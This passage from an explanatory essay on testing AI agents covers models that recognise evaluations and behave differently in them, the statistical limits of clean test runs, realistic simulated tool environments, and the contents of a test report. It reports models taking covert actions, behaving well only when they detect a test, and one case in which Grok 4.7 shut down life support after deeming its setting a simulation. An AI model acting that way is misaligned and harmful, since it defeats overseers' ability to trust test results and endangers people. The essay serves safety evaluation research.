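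Other experiments give inconsistent results. Donnelly and colleagues review one in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. They also review one that found such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports only a weak link between detecting tests and behaving differently in them, but it examines only one model's behaviour in depth.

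Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises it is being tested may behave badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. This could explain Habdank's lunar-base experiment, where Grok 4.7 often called its surroundings a simulation and shut down life support. Since recognising a test can make behaviour look safer or less safe, testers can't correct a result by assuming the effect always goes in one direction. It is better to run the same tasks with more and fewer signs of a test and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

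In the worst case, an agent with 3,000 clean test runs recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 runs counted.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, the rates on three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Agents are harder, because a realistic test has to imitate the responses of databases, websites and other tools without letting the agent damage the real ones. Williams and colleagues tested ways to make OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, in which another model imitates the tools, more realistic. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge looking for the real session in each pair chose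 the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost a coin toss, when the imitating model could consult:

- the original session;
- a copy of the code from the same date;
- a collection of past tool responses;
- read-only versions of network services.

This is encouraging for the file-tidying agent, since engineers could let it delete what appears to be the only copy of a customer record without losing anything. It does less to settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Shlegeris, because faking an opportunity to take over the world is much harder than faking a coding session, and a more capable model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed.

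### What a test report should contain

Carlsmith is right that nobody can safely test the most dangerous cases directly, so a report that claims an agent will stay safe elsewhere has to show each step of the inference. For the file-tidying agent, it would include:

- The claim itself, with the tasks, the length of the deployment, the errors that count as failures, and which of those nobody could undo.
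- The number of separate tasks, runs and failures, and the resulting upper bound. Failures should include every wrong deletion that a snapshot repaired before the final check.
- A comparison of test and live situations, with an estimate of $W$ and a list of the situations that the tests left out. The list should also name any protection that exists only in the test environment.
- Results under adaptive attack, reported separately from the average failure rate, with the attackers' knowledge, access and effort.
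- How often the agent could recognise the tests, and whether its behaviour changed when they became more realistic.
- A predicted failure rate, fixed before release, and a plan for comparing it with what happens afterwards.

Suppose the company reports 300,000 independent clean runs, a $W$ of 10, and at most one live task in 100,000 outside the tested situations. If the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use and nobody attacks it, its failure rate is at most

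$$\frac{3\times 10}{300{,}000}+\frac{1}{100{,}000}=0.011\%.$$

At that rate, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without an error. This would probably be good enough for files with a nightly backup, but a one-in-ten chance of destroying the only copy of the customer records is hard to accept. The figure for untested situations needs evidence too. By the rule of three, the company would have to examine about 300,000 live tasks and find none that its tests had missed.
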